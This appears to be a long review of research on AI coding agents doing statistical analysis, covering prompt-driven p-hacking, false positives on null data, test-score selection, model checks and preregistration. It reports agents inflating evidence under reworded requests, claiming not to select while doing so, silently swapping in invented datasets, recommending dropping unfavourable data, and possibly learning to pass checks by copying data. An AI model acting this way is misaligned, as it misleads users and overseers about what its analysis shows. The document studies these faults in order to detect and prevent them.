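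*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined analysts' estimates separately from the verdicts they drew from them. Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each analysed the immigration data 20 times. Giving the agents an anti-immigration view in the prompt changed their methods, but did not shift their estimates or verdicts overall. When Claude Code was told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed almost unchanged, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%.

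A rule for turning estimates into a verdict might require four of six outcomes to show a significant negative effect. Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code left out such a rule rather than loosening it. Checking only the coefficients would miss this, because the error is in the sentence that interprets them. The verdict flipped in only one of the two agents.

### Open requests and reworded ones

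Agents often refuse to p-hack when asked outright, but may do it when the request is reworded. Asher and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents reanalyse data from four published political-science papers with null or near-null results, in 640 sessions. According to the summary by Balani and Panda (2026) in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When a reworded request presented the search through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically, and the estimates rose most where the research design left the most choices open.

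The reworded request is hard to refuse because reporting the range of estimates from defensible specifications is good practice. The misconduct comes later, if the user publishes only the top of the range, and an agent can't tell from the request whether that will happen.

Balani and Panda removed the search by giving a language model fixed summaries of results and asking it for a report, 480 times under four framings. A second language model judged only five reports more positive than the data supported, even though a quarter of the prompts asked for the most persuasive positive case. Prompts for criticism did more harm. When the prompt asked for brutal criticism of a genuine effect, 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on it. A user who relies on a harsh AI critic to catch inflated findings could therefore reject real ones as well.

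More capable models may be easier to sway. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers and the prices of medical procedures, so they knew the right answer. The effect was delayed and differed between subgroups, which gave the analyst meaningful choices about how to estimate it. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often those whose conclusions shifted most when the prompt hinted at a desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model recognises more alternative analyses and picks up more of what the user wants. The pattern may also arise partly because a model that is usually right has more room to move away from the right answer.

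### Significant findings in data with no effects

The newest agents have reported many false positives on a task that mentions neither a belief nor a hypothesis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

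Some agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they had run. The corrections failed because the agents had seen the data before choosing which analyses to count.

Gunsilius and colleagues measure selection by resetting the agent, running it again on random subsamples of the data, and recording how often it chooses the same analysis. They then divide the rate on subsamples where that analysis looks favourable by the overall rate. A ratio of one means that the results did not influence the choice. If there is no true effect, a valid test gives a p-value of 0.02 or less 2% of the time. If an agent's ratio is 2.4, such values appear 2.4 times as often among the analyses it chooses to report, so a reported 0.02 should count as about 0.05.

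On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol had a ratio of nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna had a ratio of 2.42 even though it explicitly tried to limit its search.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the prompt added | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | A belief | Reported estimates moved towards the belief |
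| Alizadeh and colleagues | A belief | Methods, but not estimates or verdicts |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | An instruction to find support | One agent's verdicts, but not its estimates |
| Bertran, Fogliato and Wu | Framings from sceptical to openly p-hacking | Support for the hypothesis, by 34 to 66 points |
| Asher and colleagues | An open request for significance | Nothing; the agents refused |
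| Asher and colleagues | The same search, described as reporting uncertainty | Estimates, most of all in flexible designs |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | A request for a compelling finding | 54% to 98% significant results with no true effects |

The sharpest conflict is over whether a belief alone changes the estimates, because Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues reached different answers using the same survey and question. Miao and colleagues compared the one specification each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates from each run, which an agent's choice of what to report cannot affect. A belief could still have affected which models the agent tried, but that effect needs rounds of feedback to build. Miao and colleagues required ten rounds and found no difference after only the first. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex fitted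 only about 18 models in a typical run, and in three runs it stopped at two. That study also compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs, and 20 runs could easily miss it.

The wording of the prompt explains much of the rest. Asking for a compelling finding comes close to asking the AI to select among results, since a null result hardly qualifies. The rates of 54% to 98% therefore partly measure compliance with a badly designed request, though journals have long asked the same of human authors. The data also matter, because a design with few open choices leaves few analyses to search through, however the prompt is worded.

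It is less clear how much the results depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol behaved differently on the same minimum-wage data, and the experiments span several generations of models. No one appears to have run all these prompts on the same agents and datasets, so it would be premature to rank models by how easily prompts sway their results.

### Selection built into the software

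An agent can also select on results because its developers built the selection in. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Each system scores its experiments internally to decide which to report. This scoring should ignore performance on the test data, which is meant only for the final evaluation.

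To check this, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and showed both versions to the scoring step. In one comparison, that candidate was chosen 78.5% of the time with the original scores and 43.5% with the reversed ones. Both systems favoured strong test results even when the other results were weak. Training and validation scores still influenced the choice, but selecting partly on test scores inflates the reported test score in the same way as trying many methods on the test set and publishing the best one.

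In the same study, Luo and colleagues found that neither system trained on the test data. They also found no sign that the systems chose between two equally valid measures based on which made the results look better. However, the systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset without mentioning it in the papers they wrote.

Both systems are now old, but the problem persists. In December 2026, a review by Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by newer agents, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. That count covers integrity defects in general, so it does not show how common selection is.

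### Tries and cost

In a sample of 20 human teams from the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues counted about 16 models per team. Claude Code averaged 53 per run. Miao and colleagues' agents each fitted 100 models in about 15 minutes, for about $1.68.

The effect of trying more models depends on whether the search is for a significant result or for the best score. On data with no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 56% with 16 independent tests and 99% with 100. Specifications fitted to the same data overlap, so the real chances are lower, but they still clearly rise with more tries. When a system ranks models by score instead, unless each try builds on earlier results, the winner's margin over the average grows more slowly, from about 1.8 standard errors with 16 equally good candidates to 2.5 with 100.

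AI agents don't always inflate evidence more than human researchers do. Claude Opus 5.5's false-positive rate of 54% is what an analyst would get from reporting the best of about 15 independent tests, and the worst agent's rate of 98% corresponds to about 76. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues simulated a psychology researcher who took four common liberties and had a false-positive rate of 60.7%. By this rough measure, Claude Opus 5.5 inflated its findings about as much as that researcher, and the worst agent inflated them far more.

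*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B experiments, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. Searching for a significant result used to take hours of analyst time, which limited how much people searched. The agent removed that limit, and some users asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result.

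### Motive

Human researchers who p-hack usually have an incentive, such as getting published. An AI agent has no such incentive, but its training and its user can lead it to p-hack too. Developers train language models on human ratings, and Allen and Peterson note that raters may prefer answers that match their expectations. In the A/B experiments, users wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings.

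Agents make some choices that have no human counterpart. When Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory 20 benchmark datasets in random order, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. A reader who looks for a motive behind that choice, as one might with a human author, would find none.

Pressure to find something compelling is easier to remove from an AI analyst than from a human researcher, because an employer can delete an instruction to produce a compelling finding but cannot remove a researcher's wish to publish. This advantage would shrink if developers trained an agent on a fit-based reward, because the training would push the agent toward better-fitting models whatever the prompt said. None of these experiments on AI analysts trained an agent that way.

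### How much of the search is visible

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they discard, but an AI agent's log can contain all of them. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research by AI systems contained methodological faults. Its accuracy was 51%, about as good as guessing, when it read only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

Replaying an AI agent's analysis reveals more than any log of it. Gunsilius and colleagues had agents repeat an analysis many times, each time with no memory of the data, which is impossible with a human researcher. Replay works only if the agent's behaviour is stable and the user has not revised the prompt after seeing results, because the user's choices cannot be replayed.

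The advantage also depends on the user's honesty. Someone who runs an agent 50 times can publish the log of only one run, which makes the search look smaller than it was. The agent's own account can't replace the missing logs, since Gunsilius and colleagues found agents that selected strongly while claiming they did not.

People who work with an AI agent may not notice when the agent has made the choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

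### Independence between analysts

Agreement among human teams is informative because the teams work separately and have different backgrounds. Repeated runs of one language model share the same training, but Codex's methods in the immigration study were still about as varied as those of the human teams. In a pilot for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), the agents' results also differed about as much as those of human teams.

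Averaging over many agents removes errors that differ between runs, but not errors that the runs can have in common. On the immigration data, Claude Code and Codex departed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several attitudes into one scale. On the football-referee data, agents in pilot runs often stated the published conclusion before they had looked at the data, so a hundred such runs would amount to a single source.

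Human analysts who consult an AI agent may lose some of their independence too. Coin flips set the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions. These flips correctly predicted 82% of the specialists' policy recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If many research teams consult the same agent, a many-analyst study could find agreement that comes from the agent instead of the data.

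### Faults that only a program's author can introduce

A researcher who p-hacks selects from the results of tests that other people wrote. Running 100 regressions in a standard package, for example, gives 100 p-values to choose from, each of which would be valid if the researcher had planned only that regression. An AI system that writes a statistical model as code also writes part of the calculation that scores the model. It can add a bonus term to the score, count the data twice or copy the answers into the program. In the study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, the Codex runs with verse numbers typed into the code had an average error of 0.007, while the Claude runs, which had none, averaged 0.078.

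Human statisticians can also write such code, but doing so on purpose to raise a score would be fraud, and most people know that. Reinforcement learning can produce the same code without any intention to deceive.

A bonus term inflates the evidence on the first try, whereas p-hacking depends on luck and needs many tries. Correcting for the number of tries therefore can't remove the inflation from a bonus term. The final code of a p-hacked analysis can be faultless, so a reviewer has to examine the search to detect the p-hacking. A reviewer can detect a bonus term from the program's total mass, however the search was done.

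A narrowed prior is much closer to the human case, because a reviewer cannot detect the narrowing from the code alone. The reviewer also needs to know what the proposer had seen when it wrote the prior.

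## Testing whether a proposed model reproduces the data

A score ranks models against each other, so the top-ranked model may still be poor. To find out whether a model is any good, statisticians also simulate data from it and look for ways the real data differ.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

Suppose a clinic records the number of missed appointments on ten days: 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 8, 0, 5. The usual first choice for counts is a Poisson model. It has one parameter, the average rate λ, and its variance equals its mean. The clinic's counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 7.1, so they are overdispersed, or more spread out than a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

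With an exponential prior on λ that has a mean of 10, the model's log marginal likelihood is −26.4 nats. That number means little without a rival model to compare it with. A posterior predictive check needs no rival:

1. Draw a value of λ from the posterior.
2. Simulate ten new counts from a Poisson distribution with that λ.
3. Calculate a chosen feature of the simulated counts, such as their variance divided by their mean.
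4. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the share of simulated datasets in which the feature is at least as large as in the real data.

This share is the posterior predictive p-value. For the clinic, the variance divided by the mean is 3.6, and fewer than one simulated dataset in 1,000 reaches that value, so the Poisson model fails this check. A negative binomial model has a second parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean, so it can produce counts like these.

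The result depends heavily on the feature.

| Feature | Clinic's value | Simulated datasets at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Total for all ten days | 20 | 55% |
| Variance divided by mean | 3.6 | under 0.1% |
| Total for the last five days | 16 | 10% |
| Total for the last five days, with the model fitted to the first five only | 16 | 0.5% |

The total for all ten days can hardly fail the test, because the fit chose λ to match it. The last two rows show a milder form of the same problem. The total for the last five days looks very unlikely when the fit excludes those days, but unremarkable when it includes them.

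Ordinary predictive checks use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. When the model is true, a proper p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but according to *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026), the p-values from these checks tend to gather around one half. The checks therefore raise few false alarms, but they also fail to detect models that are wrong (*Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, 2022).

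*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) avoids the double use by fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest, as in the table's last row. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), the p-values are then calibrated under standard conditions. However, holding out data leaves less for the fit, which can make a faulty model harder to detect and is a real drawback with only ten counts.

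### Testing the fit on data with known answers

A predictive check takes for granted that the software has computed the posterior correctly. Simulation-based calibration tests that assumption, using artificial data for which the true parameter values are known. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure. For the clinic's model, it goes as follows:

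1. Draw a "true" λ from the prior.
2. Simulate ten counts with that λ.
3. Fit the program to the simulated counts and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws fall below the true λ. This is its rank, from 0 to 99.

After many repetitions, every rank should be about equally common. The program's 90% intervals should contain the true λ in about 90% of the simulations, and its 50% intervals in about 50%. One simulation can't show whether the program is correct, because a correct 90% interval misses the true λ one time in ten, and a faulty interval that is far too wide almost never misses it.

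The shape of the histogram of ranks helps identify the fault. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value falls too often at the extremes, and the histogram is U-shaped. A posterior that is too wide gives a hump in the middle, and a biased one gives a slope. For example, a program that conditions on every count twice produces posteriors too narrow, and its 90% intervals contain the true λ only about three-quarters of the time.

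The clinic's Poisson model passes this test, which uses counts simulated from a Poisson distribution, not the clinic's own counts. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) state in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the method cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data. They recommend combining it with predictive checks.

They also changed the test to catch a program that ignores its data and returns the prior. Such a program passes the original test because the true λ and the program's draws come from the same distribution. The revised test ranks the likelihood as well as λ. The true λ usually fits the counts it produced better than random draws from the prior do, so its likelihood ranks high more often than it should.

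Drawing λ from the prior can also test the software on datasets unlike the real one. An exponential prior with a mean of 10 often produces days with 15 or 20 missed appointments. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that tests whether the computation works given the observed data.

A constant bonus term leaves the posterior unchanged, and therefore also the simulated data and the ranks, so neither simulation-based calibration nor a predictive check can detect it. Detecting it requires checking the program's code or its total mass.

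### A language model that chooses the features

Which features are good for a predictive check depends on the model. The variance divided by the mean, for example, is a good test of a Poisson model but is of little use for checking a regression. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to choose the features. It receives a description of the dataset and the code of the proposed model, and writes each feature as a short Python function. Ordinary software then calculates each feature on the real and simulated data and finds the p-value. *CriticAL* keeps only the statistically significant discrepancies, and the language model explains them in words for whoever revises the proposed model.

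The language model is given neither the recorded data nor the proposed model's predictions. This helps avoid the problem of forking paths, since it can't choose which feature to check based on where the real data look odd. However, it may have memorized a well-known public dataset during training. Working without the data and predictions also means it sometimes misses problems that would be obvious from looking at them. On one dataset, it gave poor advice about transforming the data, even though the proposed model predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative.

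The system usually tests 24 features at once, so some would look significant by chance. Li and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A feature is then significant at the 1% level only if its uncorrected p-value is about 0.0004 or less. But if no simulated dataset reaches the real value, their formula gives a p-value of exactly zero, which remains zero when multiplied by 24. The correction therefore works as intended only if the number of simulated datasets is well above 2,400.

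Li and colleagues tested the system on artificial data. They paired some datasets with the correct model and others with a wrong one, such as a Poisson model for negative binomial counts. The false-alarm rate closely followed the chosen significance threshold. At any given false-alarm rate, the system found more real faults than a fixed check of the mean and variance. The experiment used 20 datasets for each of six pairings, which is too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% with any precision.

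Li and colleagues also showed what the significance filter adds, using simulated radon levels in houses. The levels depended on uranium in the soil and on the floor where they were measured. The initial model left out the floor, and the dataset also contained two irrelevant variables. Five of CriticAL's 20 criticisms passed the filter, and four of those correctly pointed to the floor variable. The fifth was that the model did not capture the range of the radon levels, which was correct but unhelpful. A language model that criticised the predictions without any test gave generic advice, and the models revised in response often included every available variable.

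On real datasets, revisions based on CriticAL's criticisms beat the original expert-written model by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because Li and colleagues report only the best revision for each dataset across all features and proposals, and this selection biases the revision's leave-one-out score upward.

Later work gives more reason to distrust criticism without a test. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) added a language-model critic to an automated search for predictive models of tabular data. On seven of eight datasets, the search found a worse model with an 8-billion-parameter critic than with no critic. With a 70-billion-parameter critic, it did worse than with no critic on five of six. These are point estimates, and some of the differences may be noise. Critics that use no test are still included in studies for comparison. *Model Discovery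 Agent* (2026), for instance, includes the critic from Box's loop, which judges a model from a plot of its predictions.

### Programs that run and are still wrong

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which confirm that it runs and returns output of the right form. The clinic's Poisson program would pass any such test. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models write programs with faults of this kind and how well statistical checks find them.

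They built a benchmark of 200 faulty programs with 14 types of error, each paired with a correct program. A program passed their full set of checks if

- the sampler's diagnostics were acceptable;
- the mean, standard deviation, largest value and number of zeros in the data were not extreme compared with simulated data;
- its held-out score was within 0.15 nats per data point of the correct program's score.

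| Checks used | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out score alone | 59% | 0% |
| All checks that need no other model | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the best score from a small library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
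| Full set, with the correct program's score | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged correct and faulty programs equally often, as expected, because nearly all the faults were mismatches with the data. The 88% cannot be achieved in practice, because it requires having the correct program, and anyone who had that would not need the check. The realistic range is 62% to 78%.

Xu and colleagues also left mixture models and small neural networks out of the benchmark because the sampler failed even on the correct versions. The checks would have flagged those correct models, so false alarms would be more common if they were included.

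Even the full set of checks missed some errors. It caught only 26% of programs that used a wrong formula to turn predictors into a probability or a rate, because such programs often still match the four features. Predictions that are too vague can also pass, since they cover almost any data. No predictive check can distinguish two models that make the same predictions but differ in which variables cause which.

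Xu and colleagues then had nine language models write programs from scratch for nine kinds of task, without hints about the right distribution. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran. Of those that ran, the share that were statistically wrong ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o mini. None of the nine is among the strongest models today, so current rates may well be lower.

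In the last experiment, seven of the more capable models tried to repair 98 of these faulty programs, with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback to the language model | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |
| Code review by another language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% |
| None, beyond a request to correct the program | 46% |
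| A summary of the data | 46% |
| News that all unit tests passed | 36% |

Telling a language model that its unit tests had passed was worse than telling it nothing, probably because the message implied that nothing needed fixing. A larger test on deliberately broken programs found the same pattern, with repair rates of 46% for the statistical checks, 36% for no feedback and 27% for unit tests. The 84% figure is somewhat inflated because the repair loop could compare each revision with the correct program's held-out score. The differences between kinds of feedback are more reliable than any single rate.

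### Steering generation with sampler diagnostics

RefineStat, a system by Kanda and colleagues, checks each statement of a program as a small language model writes it, and rewrites any that names a distribution or argument that PyMC doesn't have. This raised the share of programs that ran from 11% to 50%. If the fitted program then passes fewer than five of the seven diagnostic checks, RefineStat has the language model rewrite the part of the program that describes the data. If repeated attempts fail, it has the language model rewrite the priors as well.

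| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| R̂ | Whether separate runs of the sampler agree, by comparing the variation between runs with the variation within them; it should be close to 1 |
| Effective sample size, centre | How many independent draws the sampler's correlated draws are worth for the middle of the posterior |
| Effective sample size, tails | The same for the extremes of the posterior |
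| Divergences | How often the sampler's numerical steps broke down, usually where the posterior is sharply curved |
| Bayesian fraction of missing information | How easily the sampler moves between more and less probable regions |
| k̂ | Whether a few draws dominate the leave-one-out score |
| Finite score | Whether the leave-one-out score is a finite number |

These checks can expose a meaningless score. On one simulated dataset, a program that Llama 3 wrote without RefineStat scored −21.6, far above the −152.3 of the program written with it. The higher score was unusable because that program had an R̂ of 4.13 and 1,634 divergences. Its separate sampling runs had settled in different places, so the draws did not represent the posterior.

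Good diagnostics don't show whether the model is right. On the peregrine falcon counts, RefineStat used one language model to produce programs that passed all seven checks and scored −173. Its programs from another language model passed 6.5 checks on average but scored far better, at −114. The clinic's Poisson model would also pass, because its one-parameter posterior is easy to sample. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge leaving out predictive checks, which often need human judgement.

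Conversely, a sampling failure can be mistaken for evidence against the scientific hypothesis. In the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, a hierarchical model written in the centred form had an R̂ of 1.15 and 104 divergences, while the equivalent non-centred form passed. Rejecting the centred program is sensible because its draws are unreliable, but both programs express the same hypothesis.

Diagnostics matter more when a language model writes the sampling code instead of using PyMC or Stan. In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 assemble samplers from prepared components. Only 28 of 80 samplers generated with the system's checks switched off would have passed those checks. With the checks on and up to five attempts allowed, the system produced a passing sampler for all 136 models in its benchmark. These samplers closely matched trusted software wherever a comparison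 existed. Zou and colleagues still warn of silent errors and advise confirming important results in an established system.

### How often AI agents choose the wrong test

Instead of running fixed checks, one could ask an AI agent to choose how to test the model, but the agent would have to choose a valid test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine in which an agent receives a question and a dataset, picks a test, and reports a p-value and a conclusion.

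| GPT-5.4's results | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion about significance | 92.9% | 58.3% |
| Correct conclusion and a p-value close to the reference | 64.7% | 30.5% |

The hard tasks need specialised methods or contain flawed data. A conclusion is either "significant" or "not significant", so 58.3% is not much better than a coin flip. In one example, GPT-5.4 noticed that a few extreme values might distort a comparison of tumours, but still ran a linear regression and reported an association. A rank-based test, which extreme values hardly affect, found no association.

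The stricter measure probably overstates the errors, because it compares the agent's p-value with that of a single reference analysis, and competent analysts often make different defensible choices. The benchmark also has no tasks on multiple testing or Bayesian evidence, which a checker of proposed models would need to handle. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models may do better.

The results support CriticAL's approach, in which the language model only suggests what to look at and fixed code performs the test. A bad suggestion then wastes a test, which is less harmful than the false finding that a badly chosen test can produce.

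Training helps to some extent. Miao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Fisher-R1, on simulated tasks and rewarded it mainly for p-values close to the known answer. It reached the correct conclusion on 65.8% of the hard tasks. Because the reward depended on accuracy and not on significance, searching for a small p-value would not have increased it.

### When passing the check becomes the goal

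CriticAL, RefineStat and the repair loop of Xu and colleagues use checks to filter or revise programs, but none of them trains the language model to write programs that pass. A developer could easily add the checks to a training reward, and the language model could then learn to inflate its scores on them too.

The most direct way to pass a predictive check is to copy the data. A program with the clinic's ten counts typed in simulates those counts every time, so its simulated data match the real data on every feature the check compares. A two-sided check might flag the match as too perfect, but adding a little noise to the simulated counts would prevent that. The program also passes simulation-based calibration, because its posterior is correct for the absurd model it describes. The copying would be revealed only by testing the program on data that the proposer has not seen.

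A less blatant program could fit only the features that the check covers. Suppose the reward depends on the four features that Xu and colleagues used. A negative binomial model that ignores the order of the days could match all four on the clinic's data, even if missed appointments were rising from week to week.

Filtering has a similar effect without training. Checks that detect 78% of faulty programs let about one in five of them through. If the system then keeps the highest-scoring program that passes, it will favour faults that raise the score and that the checks miss.

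A more robust design would withhold some data and some features until the system has settled on a final model. A critic like CriticAL could then write new features, and software could use them to test the model against the withheld data. As with any held-out data, the protection weakens with repeated use. No one appears to have tested how well this works against a language model trained to pass such tests.

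## Committing in advance and reporting the whole search

Predictive checks and tests of total mass examine one program at a time, so they cannot reveal that a program scored best of a thousand tries by luck. Reading its code cannot reveal this either. Ruling it out requires constraining the search, disclosing it, or testing the selected program on data that the search did not use.

The best-known constraint is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. This fixes the analysis choices before anyone knows the results, so the 5% error rate holds again. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts how the practice spread. Medicine adopted it first, and ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now lists over half a million studies. Psychologists followed as evidence built up that published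 findings often failed to replicate. In a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments, 97% of the originals had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with preregistration reducing p-hacking, although careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

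For an AI system that writes statistical models, the plan would have to specify the search: the language model, the exact prompt, the number of programs, the score and the rule for picking a winner. It would not have to name the winning model. A fully automatic search is a fixed procedure, so anyone can estimate its false-positive rate by running it on pure noise, following Freedman's approach. The plan can also include contingencies. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit in advance to giving the AI more context if its accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

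Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. If the data are already available, an agent can fit 100 models in 15 minutes, and its user can then file a plan for the one that worked. The date on the plan would be genuine, and readers could not tell that the models had been fitted first.

Vaccaro deals with a similar problem in experiments that use AI agents as participants, where a new trial takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are this cheap, because cost no longer limits the search. The economist John Horton and colleagues had argued in 2023 that it has little point in such cases. Researchers using the proposed template must report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis, and must state that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can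 still hide this information, but only by making a false statement instead of leaving something out.

### When a language model does the measuring

Easily repeated analyses are especially dangerous when a language model also produces the data. Social scientists now use language models to label texts, for instance to mark sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether the labels differ between parties. Changing the model or rewording the prompt produces new labels and therefore a new test.

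In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 language models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses that were not significant with human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant with human labels, 32% lost significance and 4% reversed direction. When the two kinds of hypothesis are weighted equally, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

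Those figures are for someone who picks a model and prompt without looking at the results. Someone who could choose among all the models and prompts after seeing the results could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, or for 69.7% using only the seven best models. The human labels are an imperfect standard, because equally good labels can put a result close to the 5% threshold on either side of it. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

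Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering every model and prompt and reporting all the results. That would prevent researchers from choosing among results, but a single GPT-4o configuration chosen in advance would still have a 26% false-positive rate, because the labels themselves contain errors. Using 100 human labels and no language-model labels lowered the rate to about 10%, though such a small sample will often miss real differences.

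### Preregistering for the next language model

Once a company has released a language model, a researcher can try any number of prompts on it before filing a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that nobody can use yet:

1. Develop the prompt, settings and statistical test on existing models.
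2. Preregister them, along with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumed to be human-written, were written by AI. In the other, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the diarists' eating, and the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted a "hack" each time a configuration produced a false effect above a fixed threshold. They then checked whether the same configuration also crossed the threshold on the next model released.

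| Task | True value | Threshold for a hack | Hacks | Blocked by the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews written by AI | 0% | 3% | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Second day lower in calories | 50% | 53% | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Most of these comparisons used models that had already been released, so Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They filed a plan on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

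The food-diary result is weaker than it looks. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 flips 31% of the time, so chance alone could produce many hacks. In the published results, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold. Of those that crossed it on one model, 27% crossed it again on the next, which is close to the overall rate. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on another, which suggests that the protocol was mostly filtering out luck. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, the minimum for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level with 100 pairs.

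The review task gives better evidence that hacks can persist across models. About 12% of its combinations crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model, so a researcher who looks for configurations that work on several models could do better than chance. When Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when they considered each company's models separately, though some of those groups were very small.

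The protocol has only small drawbacks. In a simulation, the next model detected real effects about as often as a repeat measurement with the original model. The median wait for a new model was ten days. Switching to a newer model without committing in advance would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the plan was filed could still be hacked with at least one configuration.

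However, the protocol replaces the measuring instrument and keeps the old data. If the second days in a set of diaries happened to be lighter by chance, every accurate model would report the same false effect. An AI system that writes statistical models has the same limit. Waiting for a new language model would change which programs the system proposes, but the software would still score them on the same data.

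### Reporting every specification

Researchers who cannot commit in advance can report every reasonable analysis. A multiverse analysis runs all defensible combinations of choices. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each, so readers can see where a published estimate falls and which decisions affect it.

Vaccaro built a specification curve to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented them as proof that the effect is robust.

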